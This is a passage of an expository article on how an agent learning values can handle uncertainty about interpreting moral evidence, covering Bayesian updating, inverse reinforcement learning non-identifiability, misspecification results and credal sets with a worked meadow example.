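# Deciding with a set of models of what counts as moral evidence

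## Values, evidence and the models that connect them

Deciding with a set of models of moral evidence is an approach to choice for a person, committee or machine that has to learn what is valuable and is unsure how to interpret its evidence. That evidence includes reports, choices, intuitions and corrections, each of which bears on values only given an assumption about how it came about. A resident who asks for quiet may want quiet, may be repeating what her neighbours say, or may be opening a negotiation. The agent writes down such assumptions as separate models and considers several of them when it chooses, without first deciding how much weight each deserves.

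This topic draws on two bodies of work. In the theory of imprecise probability, philosophers and statisticians study beliefs too vague to express as a single number; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) surveys it. Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research on machines that have to learn their goals. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed agents that could learn and then maximise any unknown utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are). But the designers have to supply "an idea of what constitutes evidence about that utility function", and much of the difficulty lies in doing so.

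### Evidence and value hypotheses

Moral evidence here means any observation that an agent takes to bear on what is valuable or right. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) list comparisons between two courses of action, demonstrations, spoken instructions, a push that moves a robot aside, and the decision to switch a robot off. They also include the state in which people leave a room, since a neat row of shoes by the door suggests that somebody cares about order.

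Philosophers more often start from intuitions. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, Yeo treats the fact that a person has the intuition that a moral claim is true as evidence for that claim. The intuition is separate from the person's final confidence in the claim, which may still be low. Yeo is wary of counting an existing moral belief as evidence for itself, because that seems to use the same support twice.

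A value hypothesis is a possible account of what is valuable. It can be as narrow as a verdict on a single case or as broad as the claim that people owe more to their own children than to strangers. For a planning agent, a value hypothesis is a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation or to a whole course of behaviour. The agent tries to maximise the total reward.

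Writers differ over what such numbers represent. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, treats values as psychological facts about a person and represents them as outcomes paired with scores. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, mentions proposals for machines that learn "moral facts". The calculations below are the same on either view, though what would make a hypothesis true differs.

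An agent unsure which hypothesis is true can spread its confidence over several. Armstrong describes this as a probability distribution over values that changes with new information. Dewey's agent starts with what he calls "a pool of possible utility functions". The *Value learning* page on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, quotes this passage at length.

### Bayes' rule and the interpretation model

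The prior is the agent's confidence in a hypothesis before an observation, and the posterior is its confidence afterwards. To get from one to the other the agent needs an interpretation model, which states how probable each piece of evidence would be if a given value hypothesis were true. Statisticians call such probabilities likelihoods. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, Bayes' rule is:

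P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

The part before the division sign is the chance that H is true and E turns up. The part in brackets is the chance that E turns up at all.

Yeo introduces the rule with a doctor who thinks a patient has a 0.2 chance of having a disease. The test comes back positive for 0.9 of people with the disease and 0.3 of people without it. After a positive result, the doctor's confidence should be 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24), or about 0.43. The moral case has the same form. Suppose someone gives a moral claim a prior of 0.5. She thinks her probability of having the intuition that the claim is true would be 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. Once she has the intuition, her posterior is 0.9.

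A doctor can estimate the likelihoods for a test by trying it on people whose condition is already known. The likelihoods for moral evidence can't be estimated this way, because nobody has a set of moral claims already known to be true or false. Yeo offers the figures 0.9 and 0.1 only as illustrations.

Some philosophers also hesitate to apply probability to ethics because they think moral truths, if there are any, could not have been otherwise. Yeo answers that the probabilities describe how confident a person should be given her limited knowledge, and that she can be uncertain even about a necessary truth. In a draft on moral uncertainty, Hänni and Popper (2023) go further and offer a formal justification for Bayesian updating on what they call moral observations.

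Researchers who build reward-learning systems have to write out their interpretation models in full. Jeon and colleagues treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. They work out which robot behaviour each option corresponds to, and assume that the person picks an option with a probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how reliably people choose the best option. If two options differ in reward by one unit, the person picks the better one about 95% of the time when β is 3 and about 73% of the time when β is 1. When β is 0, the person picks at random, so the choice carries no information about the rewards.

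The recipe also applies to the off switch. Someone who presses it could have left it alone, so pressing it amounts to preferring that the robot halt rather than do whatever it was about to do. But the set of options is often a guess, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) gives each type of feedback its own likelihood. Comparisons and demonstrations get versions of the exponential rule. A rating depends on which of several cut-off points the quality of the behaviour passes, after some random error in judgement. For emergency stops, the paper assumes that a supervisor grows more likely to intervene as the machine's departures from the best available actions add up, and one parameter sets how unforgiving the supervisor is. The system then multiplies the prior by all the likelihoods, which is legitimate if the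 pieces of feedback are independent of one another once the reward function is fixed.

In the experiments, learning from several types of feedback jointly gave better results than learning from any single type. The method works with any likelihood a designer can write down, but the designer has to choose one before learning starts. If a supervisor presses the stop button out of boredom and the likelihood doesn't allow for that, the calculation still runs but gives a wrong result.

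To decide what to do, an agent uses its posterior to calculate the expected value of each act. It multiplies the act's value under each hypothesis by the posterior probability of that hypothesis, then adds the products. An agent with one posterior can choose the act with the highest expected value.

### Doubt about values and doubt about evidence

An agent can have two kinds of uncertainty that are easy to confuse. It is uncertain about values when it does not know which value hypothesis is true, and about how evidence bears on values when it does not know which interpretation model is right. Similarly, a forecaster may not know whether it will rain, and she may also not know whether her barometer works. If she does not know whether it works, reading it again will not necessarily help her.

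In an example from De Font-Reaulx, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. What an observer can infer about his values therefore depends on what the observer assumes about his beliefs. If the observer already knows that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake is the better explanation. But if the observer learned this by watching Ben shop, the same question arises about those earlier purchases.

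Yeo's figures show how much the second kind of doubt can matter. They concern debunking arguments, which hold that evolution, culture or psychology produced our moral intuitions in ways that had little to do with their truth. In Bayesian terms, a debunker disputes the likelihoods, not the prior or the fact that we have the intuition. Yeo starts with a prior of 0.5 and a likelihood of 0.9 that we would have the intuition if the claim were true and 0.1 if it were false, which gives a posterior of 0.9. If the second likelihood is 0.5 instead, the posterior falls to 0.64. If the intuition is equally likely either way, the posterior stays at 0.5. If the intuition is more likely when the claim is false, with likelihoods of 0.3 and 0.8, the posterior drops to 0.27, so the intuition counts against the claim. Yeo knows of no real intuitions of this last kind and illustrates it with an imaginary demon,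 an expert in ethics, who plants false intuitions.

The same dependence appears in machine learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that a correct model of the human is important for identifying the reward function. Earlier methods allowed for people who are uncertain or choose badly, but assumed that their way of choosing stays fixed, which is doubtful for anyone still learning what they like. In the discussion beneath *What is ambitious value learning?*, an online essay about learning a utility function from human behaviour, assumptions about how people choose are called a "mistake model". One model suggested there is that people may err in anything they do except describing how they want their lives to go. It was considered better than most in that discussion, but could still be wrong, since people might be mistaken about that too.

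### The meadow example

In a simple example, an agent manages a meadow on behalf of a community. The right thing to do is to keep the meadow as it is under hypothesis K, or to open it up for use under hypothesis O. The agent has no reason to favour either hypothesis, so it gives each a prior of 0.5. It then receives one report from the community, either "keep" or "open", and has three models for interpreting it.

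Under the literal model, people mostly report what is right, with occasional errors. Under the noise model, their reports are unrelated to what is right. Under the contrary model, people are bargaining, and more often than not they say the opposite of what they hold.

| Interpretation model | Chance of "keep" if K is true | Chance of "keep" if O is true | Posterior of K after "keep" | Posterior of K after "open" |
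|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Noise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contrary | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The posteriors follow from Bayes' rule. After the report "keep", the posterior of K is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9 on the literal model, 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5 on the noise model, and 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.35) = 0.3 on the contrary model. Under each hypothesis, the chance of the report "open" is one minus the chance of "keep". On the literal model, "open" has a chance of 0.1 if K is true and 0.9 if O is true, so the posterior of K after "open" is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.45) = 0.1.

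The numbers are stipulated, but all three models are worth taking seriously. The literal model is the default in much of the engineering literature. The noise model resembles a view that Lee, Robson and Sinclair explore in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, that it is never reasonable to form a moral judgement on someone else's word. They add that such testimony can still give a person reason to revise a judgement she has already made, so they do not treat it as pure noise.

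Research on bargaining provides some evidence for the contrary model. *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy* (O'Connor and Carnevale, 1997) reports a laboratory simulation in which the two sides wanted the same outcome on one issue. Participants could pretend to want the opposite and then "concede" the point in exchange for something else, and they did so in 28% of negotiations. That rate is well below the 0.7 in the table, but too high to dismiss.

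People can also have incentives to misreport when they help train AI systems. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study the method developers use to tune language models to people's comparisons between outputs. They prove that, in the worst case, one person who misreports strategically can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the person overstates a preference about something that matters to nobody. Any method that removes this incentive for all k people giving feedback can, in the worst case, achieve no more than 1/k of the best attainable welfare. Under extra assumptions, they find a method that comes close to both removing the incentive and maximizing welfare. Outside those assumptions, anyone who learns from reports has to allow for the chance that some are strategic.

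The agent can choose among three acts. Keeping the meadow is worth 10 if K is true and 0 if O is true. Opening it is worth 0 if K is true and 10 if O is true. Putting up a temporary fence and waiting is worth 4 either way.

Suppose the report is "keep". On the literal model, keeping the meadow has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and opening it has an expected value of 1. On the noise model, both are worth 5. On the contrary model, keeping is worth 3 and opening is worth 7. Waiting is worth 4 on all three models. The same report therefore favours keeping the meadow on the literal model and opening it on the contrary model.

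The agent can treat the choice of model as another uncertainty and put a single prior over the models, K and O. If it gives each model a weight of one third, independently of K and O, its posterior for K after "keep" is the average of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, or about 0.57. Keeping the meadow is then worth about 5.7 and opening it about 4.3, so the agent keeps it. With weights of 0.2 on the literal model, 0.2 on the noise model and 0.6 on the contrary model, the posterior is 0.46 and the agent opens it. In general, opening the meadow is the better choice exactly when the contrary model has more than twice the weight of the literal one, and the agent may never learn from further reports which weights are right.

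The other way is to leave out the weights, update under each model separately and keep all the results. After "keep", the agent's opinion about K then consists of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a set, called a credal set, to a committee in which each probability function represents one member's opinion. The agent now has three expected values for keeping the meadow, 9, 5 and 3, so it needs some other rule for choosing what to do.

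## Why observation alone cannot pick the right interpretation

In the meadow example, the agent cannot learn from the report which interpretation model is right. Under Bayes' rule, a model gains weight when an observation was more probable under it than under its rivals, but here all three models give "keep" the same probability. Before the report arrives, that probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 on the literal model, 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 on the noise model and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5 on the contrary model. The same is true of "open", so the weights stay at their prior values whichever report arrives.

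Yet the agent's choice depends on those weights. Let L be the weight on the literal model and C the weight on the contrary model. After "keep", the literal model puts K 0.4 above its starting point of 0.5, the contrary model puts it 0.2 below, and the noise model leaves it alone. The agent's overall confidence in K is therefore:

P(K after "keep") = 0.5 + 0.4 × L − 0.2 × C

As before, the agent keeps the meadow under equal weights (0.567) and opens it under weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 (0.46). Two agents with these different weights could agree about the prior for K, the wording of the report, the three models and the value of each act, and still do opposite things. The report gives neither a reason to move towards the other's view.

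Repeated reports could partly separate these three models, because people's reports agree more often under the literal model than under the other two. For some pairs of models, however, no number of reports helps.

### A model and its mirror

Under a mirror model, every piece of evidence points the opposite way. The mirror of the literal model gives "keep" a chance of 0.1 if K is true and 0.9 if O is true. Suppose the agent receives n reports, of which k are "keep", and the reports are independent of one another once we fix which hypothesis is true. Define two numbers:

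A = 0.9^k × 0.1^(n−k) and B = 0.1^k × 0.9^(n−k)

On the literal model, this sequence of reports has probability A if K is true and B if O is true. The mirror model swaps these two probabilities. If K and O each start with probability 0.5, both models give the sequence the same total probability, 0.5 × A + 0.5 × B. This holds for every n and k, so no sequence of reports can favour either model.

After three reports of "keep", for instance, A is 0.729 and B is 0.001, and both models give the sequence a probability of 0.365. The posterior of K is 0.999 on the literal model and 0.001 on the mirror. More reports of "keep" would push these posteriors closer to 1 and 0, but would not change how much weight the agent gives each model. If the agent gave the literal model a weight of w before hearing any reports, and gave the rest to the mirror, its overall confidence in K would approach w.

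An unequal prior changes this, but only up to a limit. Suppose the agent starts with a confidence of 0.8 in K. The first "keep" then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 on the literal model and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 on the mirror, so the literal model becomes more probable. As the run of "keep" continues, the evidence for the literal model approaches but never exceeds odds of four to one, the prior odds on K. An agent that started at 0.2 would draw the opposite conclusion from the same reports.

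If the agent gives the two models equal weight at the start, its confidence in K stays at exactly 0.8 whatever reports it hears. The probability of K together with the reports is 0.8 × (A + B) ÷ 2, the probability of the reports is (A + B) ÷ 2, and the ratio is 0.8. The agent learns only about how people report, which it infers from its existing opinion about the meadow.

### Planners and reward functions

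Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this result. They consider inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches a person and tries to work out her reward function. They describe the person by a reward function R and a planner p that turns a reward function into a policy (a rule for what to do in every situation). The planner contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes, so it serves as an interpretation model. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

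The observer in their setting knows the environment and the person's whole policy, π, so it can already predict everything she will do. Even this knowledge rules out no reward function, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. One such planner outputs π whatever the reward function is.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch theorem, a name for results showing that no method of learning succeeds without assumptions about the problem. They also use earlier work by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the machine adopts, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Regret is how much less reward a policy gets than the best policy would have gotten.

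Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling every reward changes neither the person's behaviour nor her preferences. If she always acts optimally, an observer can resolve further ambiguities by watching her in enough different environments. But this may not help if the observer doesn't know how rational she is.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) is a survey of how economists and computer scientists both run into the problem that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Both fields assume that people maximise expected reward, though their choices look partly random to an observer. This assumption can work very well. One system described in the survey was trained on 110 million Google Maps trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. The assumption was fairly safe there because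 few drivers set out to take a route they dislike.

The usual way round a no-free-lunch theorem is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, and they find that it does not help. Three absurd pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the person |
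|---|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy whatever the rewards are | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly rational |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she likes least |

Any compatible pair must contain enough information to reproduce the policy. These three contain hardly anything else, so their programs are close to the shortest possible.

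Every pair (p, R) also has a reversed version, (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the reversed pair fits the behaviour exactly as well as the original. It is also about as simple, since adding two minus signs takes little code. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish a sensible account of someone's values from its exact opposite.

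Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with qualitative arguments, that any sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify the size of each human bias, including why an irrelevant number sways people's offers more for chocolate than for wine. Their results assume a "reasonable" programming language, because one could design a language in which the right answer is a single character. The result about reversed pairs is more secure because it doesn't depend on the conjecture and requires only a language in which a minus sign adds little complexity.

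A poker hand in the paper's appendix gives a more ordinary example of the reversed pair. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the odds, that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is stronger. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives, and each explains the call.

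An observer who could see how Alice decides might find out whether she was estimating from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the observer would then have to know what the parts of her reasoning stand for, which is hard to determine in a human brain. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that in practice we could watch her play when she knows what Bob holds, but they add that we already rely on many assumptions when we interpret other people this way.

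Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which no observation can supply. People constantly judge what others want and when others have made mistakes, and they often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such assumptions.

One example in the online essay *Normative assumptions* is the assumption that people's expressions of regret are accurate. Another concerns anchoring, the tendency to offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. The essay compares this with offering more after the seller compliments the buyer, either privately or in an exchange that will be broadcast to the world. It treats the response to the number as a bias, the response to the broadcast compliment as rational, and the response to the private compliment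 as somewhere in between. The offers could be the same in all three situations, so the distinction rests on a judgement that random numbers don't matter to people and that public esteem does.

A comment below the essay applies the same reasoning to money pumps, in which someone with inconsistent preferences pays for a series of trades and ends up with the item she started with. She might simply enjoy trading, though philosophers often treat her behavior as proof of irrationality.

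### How much harm a wrong model does

A designer who accepts that some assumptions are necessary may still hope that roughly correct ones will lead to roughly correct values. Researchers have reached quite different conclusions about whether they will.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when a learner with unlimited data assumes one model of human behaviour and the person follows another. If the learner assumes that people always act optimally, no departure from that assumption is safe. The exponential rule, under which people choose better options more often, allows some departures. A learner that uses it will find the right optimal policies if and only if the person takes every action with positive probability and takes the best actions most often. A person who fits the mirror model does not meet the second condition.

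The learner can recover the whole ranking of policies only if the person also follows the exponential rule. The learner may have the wrong value of β, the number that measures how reliably the person chooses well, as long as it has the right sign, because the result covers any positive β. In the meadow example, if a true report is worth one unit more than a false one, the literal model corresponds to a β of about 2.2 and its mirror to −2.2.

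Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace this yes-or-no test with a distance between reward functions. The distance ranges from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies the same way, to 1. For the exponential rule, they show that the error stays below a given threshold exactly when the person behaves as the rule predicts for someone with a slightly different reward function. Many ordinary human failings do not produce behavior of this kind.

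Skalse and Abate also show that if the learner's model is continuous, as the exponential rule is, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can produce an error close to the maximum. If the learner is even slightly wrong about how heavily the person discounts the future, or about how actions change the environment, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5, which they describe as very large. These results limit what a learner can guarantee, but they don't show that large errors are typical. The distance used to measure error also ignores scale, so reversing someone's preferences counts as a maximal error even if she hardly cared.

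Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also begin with a worst case but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They measure the gap between the assumed and actual behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. When actions are continuous, for any set of observations and any gap, however small, they can construct a person whose behaviour stays within that gap but whose reward function the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate reward functions. The construction alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the learner observes, which is unlikely to occur by chance.

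They then add two assumptions. One is that the data single out a unique best-fitting reward function. The other is strong log-concavity, which roughly means that once a rise in some reward has made an action less attractive, a further rise won't make it attractive again. Under these assumptions:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence between the assumed and actual behaviour

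Here c is a positive constant that measures how strongly the log-concavity condition holds. Under this bound, better models of people lead to better estimates of what they want.

Hong and colleagues tested how the accuracy of the assumed model of human behaviour affects the inferred reward. They used small grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. They simulated people who were short-sighted, who underestimated randomness or who were still learning to play. They also collected games from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model came closer to the actual behaviour.

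Hong and colleagues bound the error by a multiple of the learner's mistake about the discount rate, whereas Skalse and Abate show that any such mistake can be serious. Both results can hold because the two groups consider different sets of reward functions. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the only unknown was the horizontal position of the pad in Lunar Lander and the size of the reward at the goal in the grid worlds. Neither experiment included a candidate reward function under which the player was trying to fail. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function that the environment can express, though they note that a narrower set might avoid some of their negative results.

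They also object that data rarely single out one reward function in practice. Two reward functions can be very close by the measure Hong and colleagues use, yet rank all policies in opposite orders. The hopeful result is therefore useful when a designer already knows roughly what people are trying to do, but much less useful when the designer is trying to find that out.

Mistakes about the options a person was choosing from can be just as harmful. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because she notices only their flashy packet. A robot that thinks she also saw a cheaper packet with more peanuts concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In one of the paper's simulations, the person considered only paths that ended at a goal, and the best of these crossed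 lava. The robot assumed that she had also considered a path that avoided the lava and rejected it, so it inferred a badly wrong reward function.

In the most extreme cases, the robot moves towards the opposite of the truth. But Freedman and colleagues found that most random errors in their experiments did not change what the robot did. They also prove that the harm averages to zero if the person would give the same feedback with either set of options and each set is as likely to be the person's as the robot's. That average depends on a probability distribution over mistakes about people, which the designer must also supply.

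### More realistic models since then

Work from 2026 mostly tries to make the assumptions more realistic. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) repeats that many reward functions could fit any finite set of behaviour, so the set of candidates needs some constraint. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) keeps the exponential rule but gives each feature of a task its own β, since someone demonstrating a task may take care over one feature and neglect another. The robot then puts its inferred preferences into words, and the person's answer is more moral evidence that also needs interpreting.

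Earlier research on people who are still learning what they like assumed that they either choose well apart from some noise or always take the option that has looked best so far. The method in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* also relies on assumptions, though weaker ones.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) try to estimate preferences and decision-making flaws together. They gave language models 24 persona descriptions and had them play three games in which private and shared interests conflict. From the models' choices, they estimated how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. At the same time, they estimated its tendency to ignore later rounds, discount the future, repeat earlier moves and choose inconsistently.

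Estimates from one game helped to predict choices in the others, while preferences measured with 15 established tests from behavioural economics did not consistently help. This is good evidence that the estimates capture something stable about how the models decide. It doesn't show whether the models value what was estimated or the opposite, because a planner that aims at the opposite of what it values, paired with reversed rewards, would lead to the same predictions in every game. Abels and colleagues excluded this pair when they designed their model, because the flaws they allow for do not include that kind of planning.

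### Three forms of the circularity

All of these methods have the same circularity. An agent needs an interpretation model to learn about values, but it must already know something about values to choose one. The problem appears in three forms.

**The prior over models decides which values can gain support.** Armstrong and Mindermann express this in a formula. The probability of a policy given a reward function is a sum over all possible planners:

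P(π given R) = sum over p of P(π given R and p) × P(p)

Without the prior P(p), the left-hand side is undefined and Bayes' rule can't be applied. In the meadow example, once C is more than twice L, a community that sincerely wants to keep the meadow will lower the agent's confidence in K by saying so. An agent also can't choose L and C without some view about what people want, because thinking that residents are bargaining already involves thinking that they want concessions.

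**Testing a model requires cases where the right values are already known.** Hong and colleagues could measure the error in the inferred reward because they had placed the landing pad themselves. Freedman and colleagues wrote the reward functions of their simulated people. Abels and colleagues compared their estimates with the personas they had assigned to a language model, but where the two differ, either the estimate is wrong or the language model did not adopt its assigned preferences.

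Outside the laboratory, nobody has a known answer to check an interpretation against. *Normative assumptions* considers training a machine on a database of statements that people have labelled as lies or half-truths, but objects that this is "just asking humans again, at a meta level". The labellers may also be biased or dishonest.

Starting with easy cases lets the agent reject some models, but not all of them. Almost everyone agrees that residents don't want a poisoned well, so if they ask for clean water, the agent can reject a mirror model that applies to everything they say. But it can't reject a model on which people are honest about wells and contrary about meadows. That model could be true, because people have more reason to bargain over things they disagree about. Using easy cases to interpret hard ones therefore means assuming that people report the same way about both.

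**A prior over priors also needs justifying.** Suppose the agent can't decide between equal weights and weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so it gives the equal weights a probability of h and the others 1 − h. Its confidence in K after "keep" is then h × 0.567 + (1 − h) × 0.46. It keeps the meadow if h is above 0.375 and opens it if h is below, so it has to justify its choice of h. The report "keep" can't change h, because it had a probability of 0.5 under either set of weights. A further prior over values of h would also average out to a single number, which the agent would have to justify too.

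Statisticians often add levels like this because, with enough data, the choice at the top may stop mattering much. But this works only if the models at the bottom make different predictions, and a model and its mirror make the same ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simplicity, which might seem a neutral place to stop, does not eliminate the reversed pair. An agent that refuses to weight its models does not need to justify a choice of h, but someone still has to decide which models it should consider.

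## Building a set of interpretation models, and whether that is still circular

An agent that declines to weight its interpretation models still has to specify them. The result is a credal set, an unweighted set of probability distributions. In the meadow example, each member combines the shared prior of 0.5 for K with one of the three interpretation models.

The lower expectation of an act is its lowest expected value under any member of the set, and the upper expectation is its highest. After the report "keep", keeping the meadow has a lower expectation of 3 and an upper expectation of 9. For opening it, they are 1 and 7, and for waiting, both are 4. Lower and upper probabilities are defined the same way. The upper probability of K, 0.9, is one minus the lower probability of O, 0.1.

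These summaries leave out information, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns. The values of keeping and opening add up to 10 under every member, but the ranges alone would allow them to be as low as 3 and 1 at the same time. The agent should therefore store the distributions, not just the ranges.

An agent can enlarge a credal set to its convex hull by adding every weighted average of its members. The posteriors 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 then become the whole interval from 0.3 to 0.9, which includes the 0.57 and 0.46 that agents with a single prior over the models reached. The lower and upper expectations stay the same, because an average never falls outside the range of the numbers it averages. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought credal sets should always include these averages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, he saw each average as a possible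 way to resolve the conflict between members, and thought someone suspending judgement should not rule it out.

However, although the literal model and its mirror both treat reports as independent once we fix which hypothesis is true, their half-and-half average does not. If K is true, the average gives each report of "keep" a chance of 0.5, but gives two in a row a chance of 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, when independence would require 0.25. An agent that is sure its reports are independent therefore has a reason to leave the averages out.

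### Doubtful priors and doubtful likelihoods

Statisticians often use sets of distributions when they trust the likelihood but not the prior. In *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures*, DeRobertis and Hartigan put lower and upper limits on the prior and show that Bayes' rule turns this interval into a similar interval of posteriors. Suppose the agent trusts the literal model but can say only that the prior of K lies between 0.2 and 0.8. After "keep", the posterior lies between 0.69 and 0.97. Every distribution in the set now gives K a higher probability, and more reports of "keep" would bring the distributions closer together.

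Moral evidence is different because the doubtful part is the likelihood. All three models in the meadow set start with the same confidence in K and diverge after a single report. An agent can also doubt its prior, but fixing the prior at 0.5 makes it easier to see how much of the disagreement comes from interpretation.

### Three ways to construct the set

The simplest construction is a finite list, like the one in the meadow example. The agent can give a reason for each entry and calculate its consequences separately. But the list omits the models between its entries and any the designer did not think of.

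A second method is to keep an interval of values for a parameter instead of a single value. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the exponential rule, exp(β × reward), to demonstrations, comparisons, emergency stops and corrections. An agent using this rule could keep a range of values for β. If a true report has one unit more reward than a false one, β is again about 2.2 for the literal model, 0 for the noise model and about −0.85 for the contrary model. The interval from −0.85 to 2.2 contains all three models and those between them.

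Larian and colleagues require β to be zero or more, which would exclude the contrary model. Keeping the meadow would then be at least as good as opening it under every remaining model. The agent would only need to know whether the interval should extend below zero to decide between those two acts.

The upper end matters too, because a very large β makes each piece of feedback close to conclusive. In the limit, Larian and colleagues treat feedback as a constraint that the chosen behaviour must score at least as well as the alternative. They keep every reward function that satisfies all the constraints, so a single insincere choice could permanently eliminate the true one. With five pieces of feedback of a single kind, demonstrations left the smallest range of reward functions and emergency stops the largest. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest range. The result is also an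 unweighted set, but its members are value hypotheses, and one interpretation model determines which of them remain.

The designer also has to decide whether to use one β for all the evidence. Suppose one resident says "keep" and another says "open". If both have the same β, the reports cancel out and the posterior of K is 0.5. If each resident can have any β between −0.85 and 2.2, the posterior can be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95. It is 0.95 when the resident who said "keep" is literal and the one who said "open" is contrary.

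Epsilon-contamination suits an agent that mostly trusts one model but wants to allow for errors it can't describe. It mixes the trusted model with a share ε of any model at all:

P(E given H) = (1 − ε) × trusted P(E given H) + ε × Q(E given H)

Q can be any probability distribution over the evidence, and the agent keeps the result for every possible Q. If Q has to be the same under K and O, it represents reports that don't depend on what is right, such as those of people who tick the first box on a form. Such reports can weaken the evidence but not reverse it. If the agent contaminates the model separately under each value hypothesis, Q can also represent misleading reports, such as those of people who say "keep" only when O is true.

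In the literal model with an ε of 0.1 and separate contamination, the chance of "keep" is between 0.81 and 0.91 if K is true and between 0.09 and 0.19 if O is true. The lowest posterior of K after "keep" is 0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.19) = 0.81, and the highest is 0.91 ÷ (0.91 + 0.09) = 0.91. With the same Q under both hypotheses, the range would be 0.83 to 0.9.

| Set of interpretation models | Posterior of K after "keep" |
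|---|---|
| Literal, noise and contrary models | 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 |
| Every β from 0 to 2.2 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Every β from −0.85 to 2.2 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Literal model, contaminated separately with ε = 0.1 | 0.81 to 0.91 |

In general, separate contamination lowers the lowest posterior to 0.9 × (1 − ε). The set includes the contrary model only when ε is at least two thirds, but a smaller ε can change what a cautious agent does.

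With repeated reports, the result also depends on what the share applies to. If the agent contaminates the model of each report separately, a long run of "keep" raises even the lowest posterior of K towards 1. If it contaminates the model of the whole sequence, a long run lowers that posterior, because the literal model gives any particular long sequence a very low probability, while Q can put all of its probability on the sequence that occurred. After 21 reports, all of them "keep", an apparently modest allowance for error is enough to bring the lowest posterior of K slightly below 0.5.

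### Candidates from moral philosophy

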